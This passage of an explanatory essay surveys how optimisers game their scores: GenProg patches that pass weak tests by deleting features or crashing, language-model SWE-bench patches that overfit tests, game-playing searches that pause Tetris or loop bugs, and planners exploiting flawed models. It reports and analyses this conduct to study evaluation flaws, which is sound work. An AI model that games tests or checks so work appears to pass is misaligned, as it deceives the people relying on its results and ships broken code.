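Weimer (2013) listed some of GenProg's stranger patches in a talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program always output an empty list, which counts as sorted.

Another set of tests compared a program's output file with a file of trusted answers. GenProg, which was editing the compiled program directly, produced a version that deleted the trusted file and output nothing. The comparison presumably treated two missing or empty files as equal. As with Eurisko's H59, the candidate could alter something the evaluator relied on.

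GenProg also produced programs that slept forever. The developers had tried to catch infinite loops by measuring each program's processor time, and a sleeping program uses almost none. Other candidates sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers ran the experiments, warned them about spam. The emails were a side effect rather than an exploit, since nothing suggests that they raised a score.

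A web server called nullhttpd had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. GenProg fixed the hole by removing the server's support for POST requests altogether. Five tests covered the server's other functions, but none checked that a legitimate POST request still worked. Weimer reports that adding one more test led to a good repair. He recommends checking each test to see whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it.

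### Plausible patches and correct ones

These stories show that exploits occurred but not how common they were. The published results looked good. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from the histories of eight open-source programs, which together had more than five million lines of code and about 10,000 tests.

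Qi and colleagues downloaded the GenProg, RSRepair and AE patches, applied them and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones. They call a patch plausible if it gives the correct output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it eliminates the defect. For every plausible patch they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that the patch failed and the developers' version passed. All correct patches are also plausible, so the columns below overlap.

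| System | Search | Bugs tried | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Genetic | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | Random | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | All single edits | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | Removal only, in fixed order | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg had 414 reported patches because it ran several times on each bug. Of these, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. RSRepair had 120 reported patches, counting only the first five per bug, and 44 were plausible and 4 correct. AE had 54 reported patches, of which 27 were plausible and 3 correct.

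By design, all the reported patches should have been plausible. The implausible ones had passed tests that checked a weak proxy, which is what Qi and colleagues call a check that is easier to pass than a check of the output. In libtiff, a set of tools for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which usually signals success. Of GenProg's 155 patches for libtiff, 137 gave wrong output on the existing tests.

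The error with PHP, a programming language, was more intricate. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of the language, so a patch could change the behaviour of the script that was testing it. When a Unix process ends, it leaves a status number whose upper bits hold the exit code and whose lower bits record whether a crash ended the process. GenProg's harness, the code that ran the tests and reported the results, discarded the lower bits and accepted the patch if the rest were zero. A patch that made PHP crash therefore looked the same as one that passed. According to the slides for Qi and colleagues' conference talk (2015), GenProg even accepted a version of PHP that did nothing except exit with code 0.

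Of 196 PHP patches, 167 were implausible. The other 137 of GenProg's 304 implausible patches were for libtiff. Weimer had described the PHP flaw in his talk two years earlier but did not say how many of the published repairs depended on it.

Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one command to return or exit. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Typically, only the test that exposed the bug used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made the suite pass.

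Some of these deletions were dangerous. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for numbers too large for the program to store. The test suite covered a case where the check was triggered wrongly, but no case where it was needed. The patches removed the check and reopened a security hole that would let a remote attacker run code. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

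### Two patches, line by line

A deletion is not necessarily an exploit. Qi (2015), in a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, examined GenProg's patches for its first set of small programs. One was for `look`, which finds the lines in a sorted file that begin with a given string. The program sometimes got stuck in an infinite loop. GenProg changed one line:

```
before:   mid = (top + bot) / 2;
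after:    exit(0);
```

The original line picks the midpoint of the part of the file that `look` still has to search. With the patch, the program opens the file, reaches this line and stops. It can no longer get stuck, and it returns exit code 0, which signals success, but it never prints anything. The test scripts checked only the exit code. Even a script that compared the output would have accepted the patch, because the correct output in every test was empty. A test that searched for a word in the file and checked the output would have exposed the problem.

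One of GenProg's two successes among the 105 bugs was also a deletion. It concerned a PHP function that compares part of one string with another. With simpler names, the code was roughly this:

```
1   if (start >= length1) return an error;
2   if (limit > length1 - start)
3       limit = length1 - start;
4   count = limit, or a default if limit is 0;
```

Line 1 rejects a starting point beyond the end of the first string. Lines 2 and 3 reduce the limit to the number of characters left in that string, and line 4 sets how many characters to compare. If the remaining text is "de", the second string is "dexyz" and the limit is 5, lines 2 and 3 reduce the limit to 2, so PHP compares only "de" with "de" and can wrongly treat the strings as equal. GenProg deleted lines 2 and 3, as PHP's developers had done.

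The other success was the removal of Python's support for two-digit years, a feature the developers had decided to drop rather than a bug. Qi and colleagues count 36 such deliberate changes among the 105 "bugs". All five of GenProg's correct patches were deletions, so the other 99 of its 104 deletions were wrong.

Qi also examined the published patch for nullhttpd. The patched server still answers every POST request with an error, which is hard to reconcile with Weimer's remark that one more test was enough.

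### What stronger tests did

Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added their new tests and reran GenProg with the same random seeds wherever it had produced a wrong patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After Qi and colleagues wrote two more tests to catch these, GenProg found no patches.

This keeps the search procedure and repairs the evaluator, as Ofria did with his filter in Avida. New exploits appeared after the first fix, as the strong claim predicts, but only for two bugs and only once. Ofria's programs kept replicating after his last fix, whereas GenProg no longer found any patches that passed the tests. Better tests removed the exploits but did not make correct patches easier to find.

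There may have been no correct patch that GenProg could build. Qi and colleagues compared it with SPR, a newer system with a wider range of possible changes. SPR's range included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could build only 3 of those patches. They also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers, which found that only 3–17% could have been assembled entirely from lines already in the program.

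### Comparing the procedures

The systems did not all try the same bugs, but the paper lists results for each bug, so they can be compared more fairly on the 24 that all four attempted. GenProg found plausible patches for 12 of these, RSRepair for 10, AE for 13 and Kali for 14. All four found correct patches for the same two bugs. Genetic, random and exhaustive search therefore differed little in how many bugs received a wrong patch that passed the tests. The exploits did not depend on evolution, randomness or learning from earlier candidates.

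However, the procedures were more alike than their names suggest. Most of the bugs had a single failing test, and GenProg's score did not rise when a patch came closer to passing a test. Its genetic search therefore had little to guide it and could easily become random search. RSRepair reportedly needed fewer trials than GenProg to find its patches. Ten generations of 40 candidates are also only 400 trials, compared with 24,000 in one of Sims's runs.

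The systems also searched similar sets of possible patches. RSRepair and AE are modified versions of GenProg, and Qi and colleagues designed Kali after seeing how many of the other systems' patches were deletions. If a set contains many harmful deletions that pass the tests and hardly any correct repairs, any search method will mostly return deletions.

The number of plausible patches is not a fair measure of search strength. GenProg, RSRepair and AE originally ran with the faulty scripts, so a run could end on a patch that merely crashed PHP. Kali ran with the corrected scripts, which rejected such patches, so its search had to continue. Kali also searched the whole program, while the other systems had to be given the file to change.

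A simple calculation shows why the range of patches matters so much. Suppose a share $c$ of the patches a system tries are correct, and a share $f$ of the wrong ones pass the tests anyway. The share of accepted patches that are correct is then

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)f}$$

Qi and colleagues argue that a test suite can be adequate for human programmers but hopeless for GenProg, as these invented numbers illustrate. If one patch in 10,000 is correct and one wrong patch in 1,000 passes the suite, only about 9% of the accepted patches are correct, whether the system tries them at random or in order. If a programmer is right 60% of the time, about 82% of the accepted patches are correct, even with a much worse suite that misses a third of the mistakes.

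A system can therefore do better on the same weak tests by trying better patches. Prophet, a successor to SPR, learned from a large collection of human patches which features successful ones tend to have, and tried the most promising candidates first. In the figures from the conference talk, Prophet had plausible patches for 42 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 15, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. So Prophet had correct patches for about 36% of the bugs it patched plausibly, compared with 11% for GenProg. The choice of system affected how often the accepted patch was wrong, although most of the bugs that Prophet patched plausibly still had no correct patch.

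### Replies from GenProg's developers

Weimer argued in 2013 that a repair can be no better than the weaker of the technique and the test suite. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues keep to that view in a retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025). They write that tests describe only part of what a program should do, so it is always possible to construct a wrong program that passes them. They defend using tests because most real software has no fuller specification.

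They also think that comparing a patch with the developers' own fix is probably too strict. One GenProg patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, removed a faulty loop, and this limited a certain kind of tag to values up to 127. The developers' fix had no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave the same in practice.

In another case, a patch closed a security hole in PHP by disabling single-character replacement. When the team replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Disabling a feature this way might be acceptable in an emergency when no human operator is available.

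This is a fair point about how much harm a deletion does, but it does little to defend the 55 reported fixes. Qi and colleagues rejected patches because they gave wrong results on a specific input, not because they differed from the developers' code. Most of GenProg's patches had already failed on the inputs in the original test suite.

Researchers now usually call the problem overfitting, a term from statistics for a model that fits its data too closely to work on other data. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, credit the point to Qi's paper and to one by Smith and colleagues from the same year. A patch overfits if it passes the tests that guided the search but fails on other inputs. Researchers therefore often check patches against tests that the repair system never saw.

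### Repair by constraint solving

Some repair systems turn the tests into logical constraints instead of working by trial and error. They give the constraints to a solver, a program that finds values or expressions that satisfy all of them. NOPOL, for instance, uses a solver to replace faulty conditions in `if` statements.

An exact method can overfit just as easily. Suppose a condition should be true whenever $x$ is less than 3, and the tests require it to be true for $x = 1$ and false for $x = 5$. A solver could return the condition $x = 1$, which passes both tests but is wrong for $x = 2$. The solver is working correctly, since $x = 1$ and $x < 3$ both pass the tests.

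Qi and colleagues cite an evaluation of GenProg, Kali and NOPOL on 224 bugs in Java programs. The evaluators examined 42 plausible patches by hand and found only 8 that were undoubtedly correct. This extends the pattern to another programming language and to a very different method, NOPOL, although the total does not separate NOPOL's patches from the others.

### Patches written by language models

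Language models have since taken over much of this work. The best-known test of them is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and writes a patch. The problem counts as solved if the patch passes the project's tests, including those the developers added with their own fix.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a patch that resembles GenProg's. A mathematics library wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user had switched off automatic evaluation. A system called CodeStory wrote a patch that skipped the check whenever automatic evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but it also removed the correct error for coordinates that really are imaginary.

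That study examined three systems. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), 7.8% of the passing patches failed when the study ran all the available tests. Another 2025 study, *UTBoost*, found a problem similar to GenProg's script errors. SWE-bench's code for reading test results had missed many of the results, so 79 wrong patches had counted as passes on the Verified set.

Stronger tests have raised estimates of how many passing patches are wrong. Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems and used language models to write harder tests. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one problem, the program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

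New tests can be wrong too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 90 of these patches, all for the web framework Django. Of the 60 that the harder tests had rejected, 8 were correct, and most of those had been rejected because a test required a detail of the official fix that was not in the problem description. Of the 30 that had passed, 3 were wrong. If those rates held for all 11,041 patches, about a quarter would be wrong, but the sample is small and from a single project.

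Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure with a different method in *SWE-Proof*. For each of the 500 problems, they wrote a formal specification, which states mathematically what the new code must do, and used it to look for inputs on which a patch fails. They found such inputs for about a quarter of the passing patches by the model Claude Opus 4.8.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a higher figure, but it measures whether maintainers would accept a patch. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed. Maintainers can reject working code for reasons such as quality, and the models had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

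OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, mainly because of contamination, meaning that models may have been trained on the problems or their solutions. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI also warns of tests so strict that they reject valid solutions.

These percentages count wrong patches without separating gaming from mistakes. GenProg kept or discarded each patch using the same tests that later counted as proof of success. But a language model on SWE-bench normally doesn't see the deciding tests, so many of its wrong patches may be mistakes that the tests failed to catch. Ma and colleagues also raise the possibility that models deliberately exploit incomplete tests.

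Their study also tried replacing the tests with a stricter formal specification. When the model received a correct specification, its success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own first, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the usual fault was that they covered only part of the required behaviour. The test for the sorting program had the same fault, since it required the output to be in order but not to contain the items from the input.

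## Planners and simple search methods in video games and robot simulators

Program-repair systems depend on tests that people have written, whereas Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, tried to avoid writing a score. His program learnfun derives one from a recording of somebody playing a Nintendo game, and a second program, playfun, searches for button presses that raise it. Playfun is a planner, meaning it tries out sequences of actions before committing to any. It has no neural network and no trained policy (a learned rule for turning the state of the game into a move). The paper appeared at a joke conference on 1 April, but the programs are real, and Murphy released the code and videos.

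### A score made from memory bytes

The Nintendo console has 2,048 bytes of general memory, and its games usually keep facts such as Mario's position at fixed places in it. Murphy assumed that winning means some of these values go up. One byte is often not enough to track progress. For example, the level number drops from 4 to 1 when Mario moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1. Learnfun therefore looks for ordered lists of bytes and compares them in dictionary order, so the first byte that differs determines which list is greater. In this order, the pair (world, level) rises from (1, 4) to (2, 1).

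Learnfun builds a list by adding bytes at random. It accepts a byte only if the list never falls during the chosen part of the recording and the new byte makes it rise at least once. It makes many lists and gives more weight to those that are much higher at the end of the recording than at the start.

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console and can save the game's complete state and return to it. It keeps 40 possible futures, each 50 to 800 frames long at 60 frames per second, made mostly from ten-frame pieces of the human player's input. In each round, it takes the first ten frames of every future as a possible next step, tries each step with all the futures after it, and commits to the most promising step. It then replaces the worst futures. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

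### Mario, Bubble Bobble and Tetris

Playfun completed the first level of Super Mario Bros. every time. It also exploited a bug that makes the game treat any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. In one run, Mario bounced off one enemy into the feet of another just as he began to fall, and the second bounce took him to a platform he would otherwise have missed. Murphy was delighted and counted bug exploitation among the method's attractions. The bounce went against what Nintendo's designers intended but not against what Murphy wanted, much as Eurisko's fleets did not go against what Lenat wanted.

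During development, the search sometimes settled on pressing no buttons, because some of the lists contained a frame counter or the current position in the music, which both rise even while Mario stands still. Murphy kept the same score but changed the search, capping the weight that any piece of input could acquire and keeping some futures completely random.

In Tetris, playfun dropped pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Murphy suspects this was because the game gives a few points for placing a piece. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun paused and never resumed. It could search up to 13 seconds ahead, so the search presumably showed that playing on led to a game-over screen, while pausing lost nothing. It could press Start to pause because the human player had needed that button to get through the menus.

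Pausing was also useful in Bubble Bobble, a game about two dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles. When the futures it simulated looked bad, Playfun paused for about a thousand frames until it randomly found a good one, then resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing in Tetris was an exploit because it preserved the score without playing the game. The Tetris exploit and the waiting in Bubble Bobble are strong evidence for the weak claim. Playfun learns a little by adjusting the weights of pieces of input, but nothing in it resembles a neural network or a policy trained on rewards.

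### An undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which points are so rare that researchers use it to test exploration. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, searched it with 128 copies of the game in four groups. Each copy repeats a random action for a few steps, occasionally switching to another. Each group's leader is the surviving copy with the most points, and ties go to the copy in the least familiar state. If the player dies in one copy, the program resets that copy to the leader's state, and from time to time it resets the whole group. A neural network estimates familiarity but does not choose actions.

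The search found a bug in one room of each level. If the player jumps from a rope and touches the platform where a skull rolls back and forth, a key disappears and the player receives points. A new key later appears in another room, so the player can repeat the trick forever. Points take priority over novelty, so a copy that repeats the trick becomes the leader, and the resets lead the other copies into the same loop. Mhammedi and Cohan prevented this by checking the screen whenever the player gained points and treating the trick as a death.

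Researchers had used the game for years without documenting this bug. That fits the idea that stronger search exposes more flaws. The new method averaged 98,249 points during exploration, while Go-Explore, an earlier method that also returns to saved states, averaged 43,791. But earlier agents may have used the bug without anyone noticing. The search also relied on the network's familiarity estimate and could not finish the first level without it. The case shows that a search can find such a loop without a trained policy, but not that it can do so without a network.

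Go-Explore ran into a different flaw. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that the game's score overflows above one million, which the standard research emulator recorded as a loss of a million points. No earlier program had scored highly enough on this game for the flaw to matter. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes the same problem in Asterix, where an almost perfect player could get a lower reported score than a weaker one. Because such errors lower the reported score, a search is not rewarded for triggering them.

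### Evolved players of Q\*bert and tic-tac-toe

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s to train a neural network to play Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. The network had about 1.7 million parameters and took the screen image as input, so it differed from a typical deep reinforcement learning agent only in being trained without gradients.

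Like the strategy that Qiu and colleagues used on language models, it scored noisy copies of the network, 798 in each generation, but it used only the noise from the 50 best. If $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise in the copy with the $j$-th highest score and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes, the next network was

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma\sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\varepsilon_j$$

The weights $w_j$ depend only on rank, so a copy that scores a million points has no more influence than one that beats the rest of its generation by ten.

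One evolved player stopped trying to finish the level. It waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life but earned enough points for a new one. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz, later wrote that the game has a known bug and does not count the jump as a lost life. If the earlier account is right, there was no programming error, and the game's rules made the jump worthwhile. In both accounts, the player could repeat the jump until time ran out.

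Another player finished the first level and then hopped around apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, the game stayed on the same level, and the score rose to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

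The network could not trigger the blinking reliably. In 30 test games with slightly different starts, it scored low in 22 and averaged 263,242, which is consistent with scores just under a million in the other eight. The other two runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Three runs with a different evolution strategy and the same computing time averaged between 4,300 and 12,775. So at most one of these six runs learned to exploit the blinking platforms on a large scale, although the flaw was available to all six.

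It is less clear whether reinforcement-learning agents have used these bugs. The earlier record was about 24,000, so no earlier agent with a published score can have exploited the blinking platforms for long. DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning method, scored 10,596. *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* reports later tests of three evolution strategies with much simpler players. Their best game scored 14,700, so they evidently missed the blinking platforms too.

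But reinforcement learning has found similar tricks in other games. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learn to die at a precise moment in Road Runner so that they can repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. The version of Go-Explore that trains a policy learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. Like the player that jumped off the pyramid, these agents used deaths to their advantage because the scoring penalized them little for dying.

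The tic-tac-toe players that crashed their opponents were also evolved networks. Lehman and colleagues report that most of the other students entered typical search-based programs. The evolved networks chose coordinates with exponential output units, so a small change inside a network could move its choice very far. Raising a unit's input from 5 to 20 raises its output from about 148 to about 485 million.

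### Random search for walking robots

A common test in MuJoCo is to make simulated bodies run. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) used linear controllers, which multiply the body's measurements by a table of numbers to get the forces at its joints. These controllers have no hidden layers and are much simpler than the usual neural networks.

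The search starts with every entry in $M$ at zero. In each round, it picks several random directions $\delta_k$ and tests the controller after a small step in each direction and after the opposite step. If these earn rewards $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$, the update is

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k$$

The sum covers the $b$ directions whose better test scored highest, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the sum. The full method also rescales the measurements to similar ranges.

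This was enough to compete with deep reinforcement learning. The table compares the highest average rewards with those of two such methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), whose figures are approximate:

| Body | Simulated steps | Random search | SAC | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 | 1,250 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 | 1,800 |
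| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 | 800 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 | 0 |

On the simulated humanoid, random search found controllers with an average reward above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. Mania and colleagues repeated the search with 100 different random seeds and found that some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. They note that earlier researchers had also seen several gaits in humanoid models.

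The gaits are valid if the benchmark is only meant to reward fast movement, but they are exploits if it is meant to produce a plausible way of walking. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht suspects that the benchmarks have more to do with exploiting approximations in MuJoCo than with learning to walk sensibly. This judgement is based on the high scores of such simple controllers. A direct test would be to run the same controllers in a more accurate simulator and see how many still worked.

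Standing still is a clearer exploit. The humanoid receives a bonus of 5 points for every step in which it has not fallen, so standing for all 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Falling forwards at the end can take the total above 5,000. Other researchers had used rewards of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success, and a humanoid can pass the lower one by standing still. Random search found controllers that kept bodies standing still. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during the search and restored it for the final evaluation.

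The same bonus may have helped other methods. Many reinforcement-learning agents choose their actions partly at random, which keeps the body moving and makes them less likely to get stuck standing still. The linear controllers have no such randomness. Standing still was a local optimum, like the plain wire in Thompson's circuit experiments, because running could earn more reward. Whether a search gets stuck there depends on how it explores as well as on the score.

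### Planning with a wrong model

Playfun planned in the same emulator that played the game, so its predictions were always correct. A robot's planner usually has only an approximate model of the world, so a plan can score well in the model and fail when the robot carries it out, even if the score measures exactly what the designer wanted.

Let $V(a)$ be the true value of plan $a$ and $e(a)$ the error in the model's estimate, so that the planner sees $V(a)+e(a)$. Suppose it chooses plan $a^*$, but plan $b$ is really the best. Since $a^*$ looked at least as good as $b$,

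$$V(b)-V(a^*) \le e(a^*)-e(b)$$

The loss can be no greater than the amount by which the model favours the chosen plan over the best one.

Overrating a plan is more dangerous than underrating one. If the model overrates a terrible plan, the planner may choose it over every good one. If the model underrates a bad plan, the planner would have rejected that plan anyway, and if it underrates only the best plan, the planner takes the second best. The Traveller designers' linear model probably made this second error on a larger scale by underrating whole fleets of small ships.

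Suppose a planner has 10,000 plans to choose from. All but one are worth 10, and the model rates them correctly. The other would wreck the robot and is worth −100, but the model rates it at 15. The model's average error is only about 0.01. Choosing at random would wreck the robot once in 10,000 attempts on average, while a planner that compared every plan would wreck it every time. Even when no single error stands out, choosing the highest of many noisy estimates tends to select an overestimate. Engineers can also use this tendency to look for failures on purpose.

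Real planners face many more possibilities. A Nintendo controller has 256 button combinations, so there are about $10^{24}$ ten-frame sequences. Many plans lead to situations in which nobody tested the model. In a long plan, each prediction also starts from the previous one, so errors can build up.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) shows the problem in a chemical reactor controlled by three valves. The researchers trained a neural network on data from a conventional controller and used it to plan the valve settings. The planned settings changed abruptly, and the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction. The paper calls planning "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model", meaning that the planner in effect searches for inputs that make the model's predictions fail. Because the model was a neural network and the planner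 used gradients, the case does not support the weak claim.

The mechanism does not need a neural network. *GP-ILQG* (2017) describes a planner that starts from a simulator's equations and uses real data to correct them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty. In simulated tests, the planner's performance approached the optimum within a few rounds. But the method needs an initial controller based on the uncorrected equations. The paper reports no exploit, but it warns that this controller could cause catastrophic damage to a robot before there is any data to correct the model.

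Classical planners, which chain symbolic actions with stated conditions and effects, have the same weakness in principle. If the model omits the condition that a door must be unlocked, the planner may choose a route through a locked door because it looks shortest. Documented examples seem to be rare, perhaps because engineers treat them as ordinary modelling mistakes and fix them without publishing.

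An alarm that detected bad predictions could help, but it may be hard to build. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested whether any signal available during a simulation could show that the current prediction had become worse than assuming that nothing had changed. A score based on the consistency of the robot's predicted motion did no better than chance. When the researchers used it to decide when to reset the simulator to the robot's true state, the final error was 10.1% higher than with the same number of resets on a fixed schedule. One difficulty is that a wrong prediction can be consistent with itself. The audit covered one simulator and did not include a planner, which would favour any errors that made its plans look better.

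## Exact optimisation of structures, diets and investment portfolios

Playfun and the random searches for walking robots tried only a tiny share of the possible candidates. Some mathematical methods can instead calculate which candidate has the best score, without testing candidates one by one. They have no population, usually make no random changes and carry nothing over from one problem to the next. Gaming still occurs with these methods, so it doesn't depend on any of those features.

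### Dantzig's diet

Linear programming, which Traveller's designers used to look for the best fleet, finds the quantities $x$ that solve

$$\text{maximise } c\cdot x \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax \le b,\; x \ge 0$$

In a diet problem, $x$ lists the amount of each food, $c$ gives the benefit per unit of each food, and each row of $A$ and $b$ sets one limit, such as the maximum number of calories. The limits define a region with flat sides, and if there is a best solution, at least one corner of the region is a best solution. George Dantzig's simplex algorithm of 1947 moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. A diet at a corner contains no more foods than there are limits, so these diets tend to consist of large amounts of a few foods.

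*When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (Conversable Economist, 2025) quotes Dantzig's account of the first large test of his simplex algorithm. The task was to find the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements, using data on 77 foods that the economist George Stigler had published in 1945. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to find the answer, $39.69 a year. Stigler's method, which was not guaranteed to find the minimum, had come within 24 cents of it. Dietitians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste and variety. Stigler knew what his score left out, and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

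In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to eat whatever the computer at the RAND Corporation prescribed. He limited the diet to 1,500 calories a day and maximised the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. The program chose from more than 500 foods.

The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water, so all of its weight counted as filling. Dantzig removed it, and the next diet called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes. The program then prescribed two pounds of bran and, after he limited bran, two pounds of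 molasses. His wife, Anne, then put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

The vinegar result was due to a wrong number, and the bouillon result to a requirement that nobody had written down. Because the flaws differed while the search procedure stayed the same, this is a better series of exploits than Krcah's two jumpers, whose scores shared one mistake. Bran and molasses count as one flaw because Dantzig thought their nutritional contents were similar.

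The amounts are less reliable. Vinegar has roughly 200 calories a litre, so 1,500 calories allow about two gallons, not the 500 in the story. Either the data also understated vinegar's calories or the figure grew in the forty years before Dantzig published the story. *Optimized Diet*, a section of a linear-programming textbook, gives the amount as several litres and describes the story's truth as "not entirely out of the question".

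In a smaller example from the textbook, a restaurant must add vitamins A and C and 4 grams of fibre to each dish, using carrots, cabbage or unsaleable pickled cucumbers. One euro buys 40 grams of fibre as carrot or cabbage but 67 grams as cucumber. The cheapest solution costs 7 cents a dish and consists of 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber. Limiting the cucumber to 100 grams would raise the cost to only 9 cents. The score exaggerates the absurd dish's advantage only slightly, but an exact method selects the best-scoring dish however small its advantage.

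### Checkerboards in stiff parts

Topology optimisation is a method for deciding where to put a limited amount of material so that a part bends as little as possible under a load. The software divides the available space into small squares, called finite elements, and gives each a density $\rho$ from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid). It calculates how far the corners of the squares move under the load and estimates the movement inside each square from the movement of its corners. The score is the compliance, where lower is better. It is calculated by multiplying each force by the distance its point of application moves and adding the results.

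A common version makes the stiffness of each square proportional to $\rho^p$. With $p = 3$, a half-dense square has only an eighth of the stiffness of a solid one, so partial densities add little stiffness for the material they use, and the design moves towards solid and empty areas. The search involves no randomness. At each step the software calculates how much a small change in each density would alter the score, and shifts material accordingly.

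Many of the resulting designs had areas where solid and empty squares alternated like a checkerboard. According to *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998), engineers at first took these areas for a discovery. The mistake was reasonable, because theory predicts that the best structures often contain finely perforated material. In *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, Díaz and Sigmund (1995) compared the calculated stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboard's stiffness was artificially high. Jog and Haber reached the same conclusion a year later.

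We can work out the size of the error for the simplest elements, which have a node only at each corner. Suppose a whole checkerboard stretches evenly. Every solid square is then under the same stress, and it exerts equal and opposite forces on its opposite corners. Two solid squares meet diagonally at each node, so their forces cancel and the even stretch satisfies the software's equations exactly. Half of the squares are solid, and each resists as much as it would in a solid block. The calculated stiffness is therefore

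$$E_{\text{checkerboard}} = \tfrac{1}{2}E_{\text{solid}}, \qquad E_{\text{even}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{p}E_{\text{solid}}$$

With $p = 3$, a checkerboard appears four times as stiff as the same amount of material spread evenly. In a real part, solid squares that touched only at points would have almost no stiffness, because the material would give way at the contacts. Four-node elements cannot represent such concentrated deformation. Smaller squares do not correct the error, because the checkerboard's calculated stiffness is half that of solid material whatever their size.

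Elements with eight or nine nodes represent the deformation better and mostly prevent checkerboards, but they take much more computing time. In one example that Sigmund and Petersson cite, they prevented checkerboards only when $p$ was below 2.29. If a checkerboard and an even spread look equally stiff at that value, these elements still gave the checkerboard about 20% of the stiffness of solid material, since $(1/2)^{2.29} \approx 0.20$. A heavier penalty on partial densities would then make the checkerboard look stiffer than the even spread, so the optimiser could still exploit the remaining error.

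The usual remedy is a filter that Sigmund introduced in 1994. For each square $k$, it replaces the calculated effect of a density change, $\partial f/\partial\rho_k$, with a weighted average over the squares within a distance $r_{\min}$:

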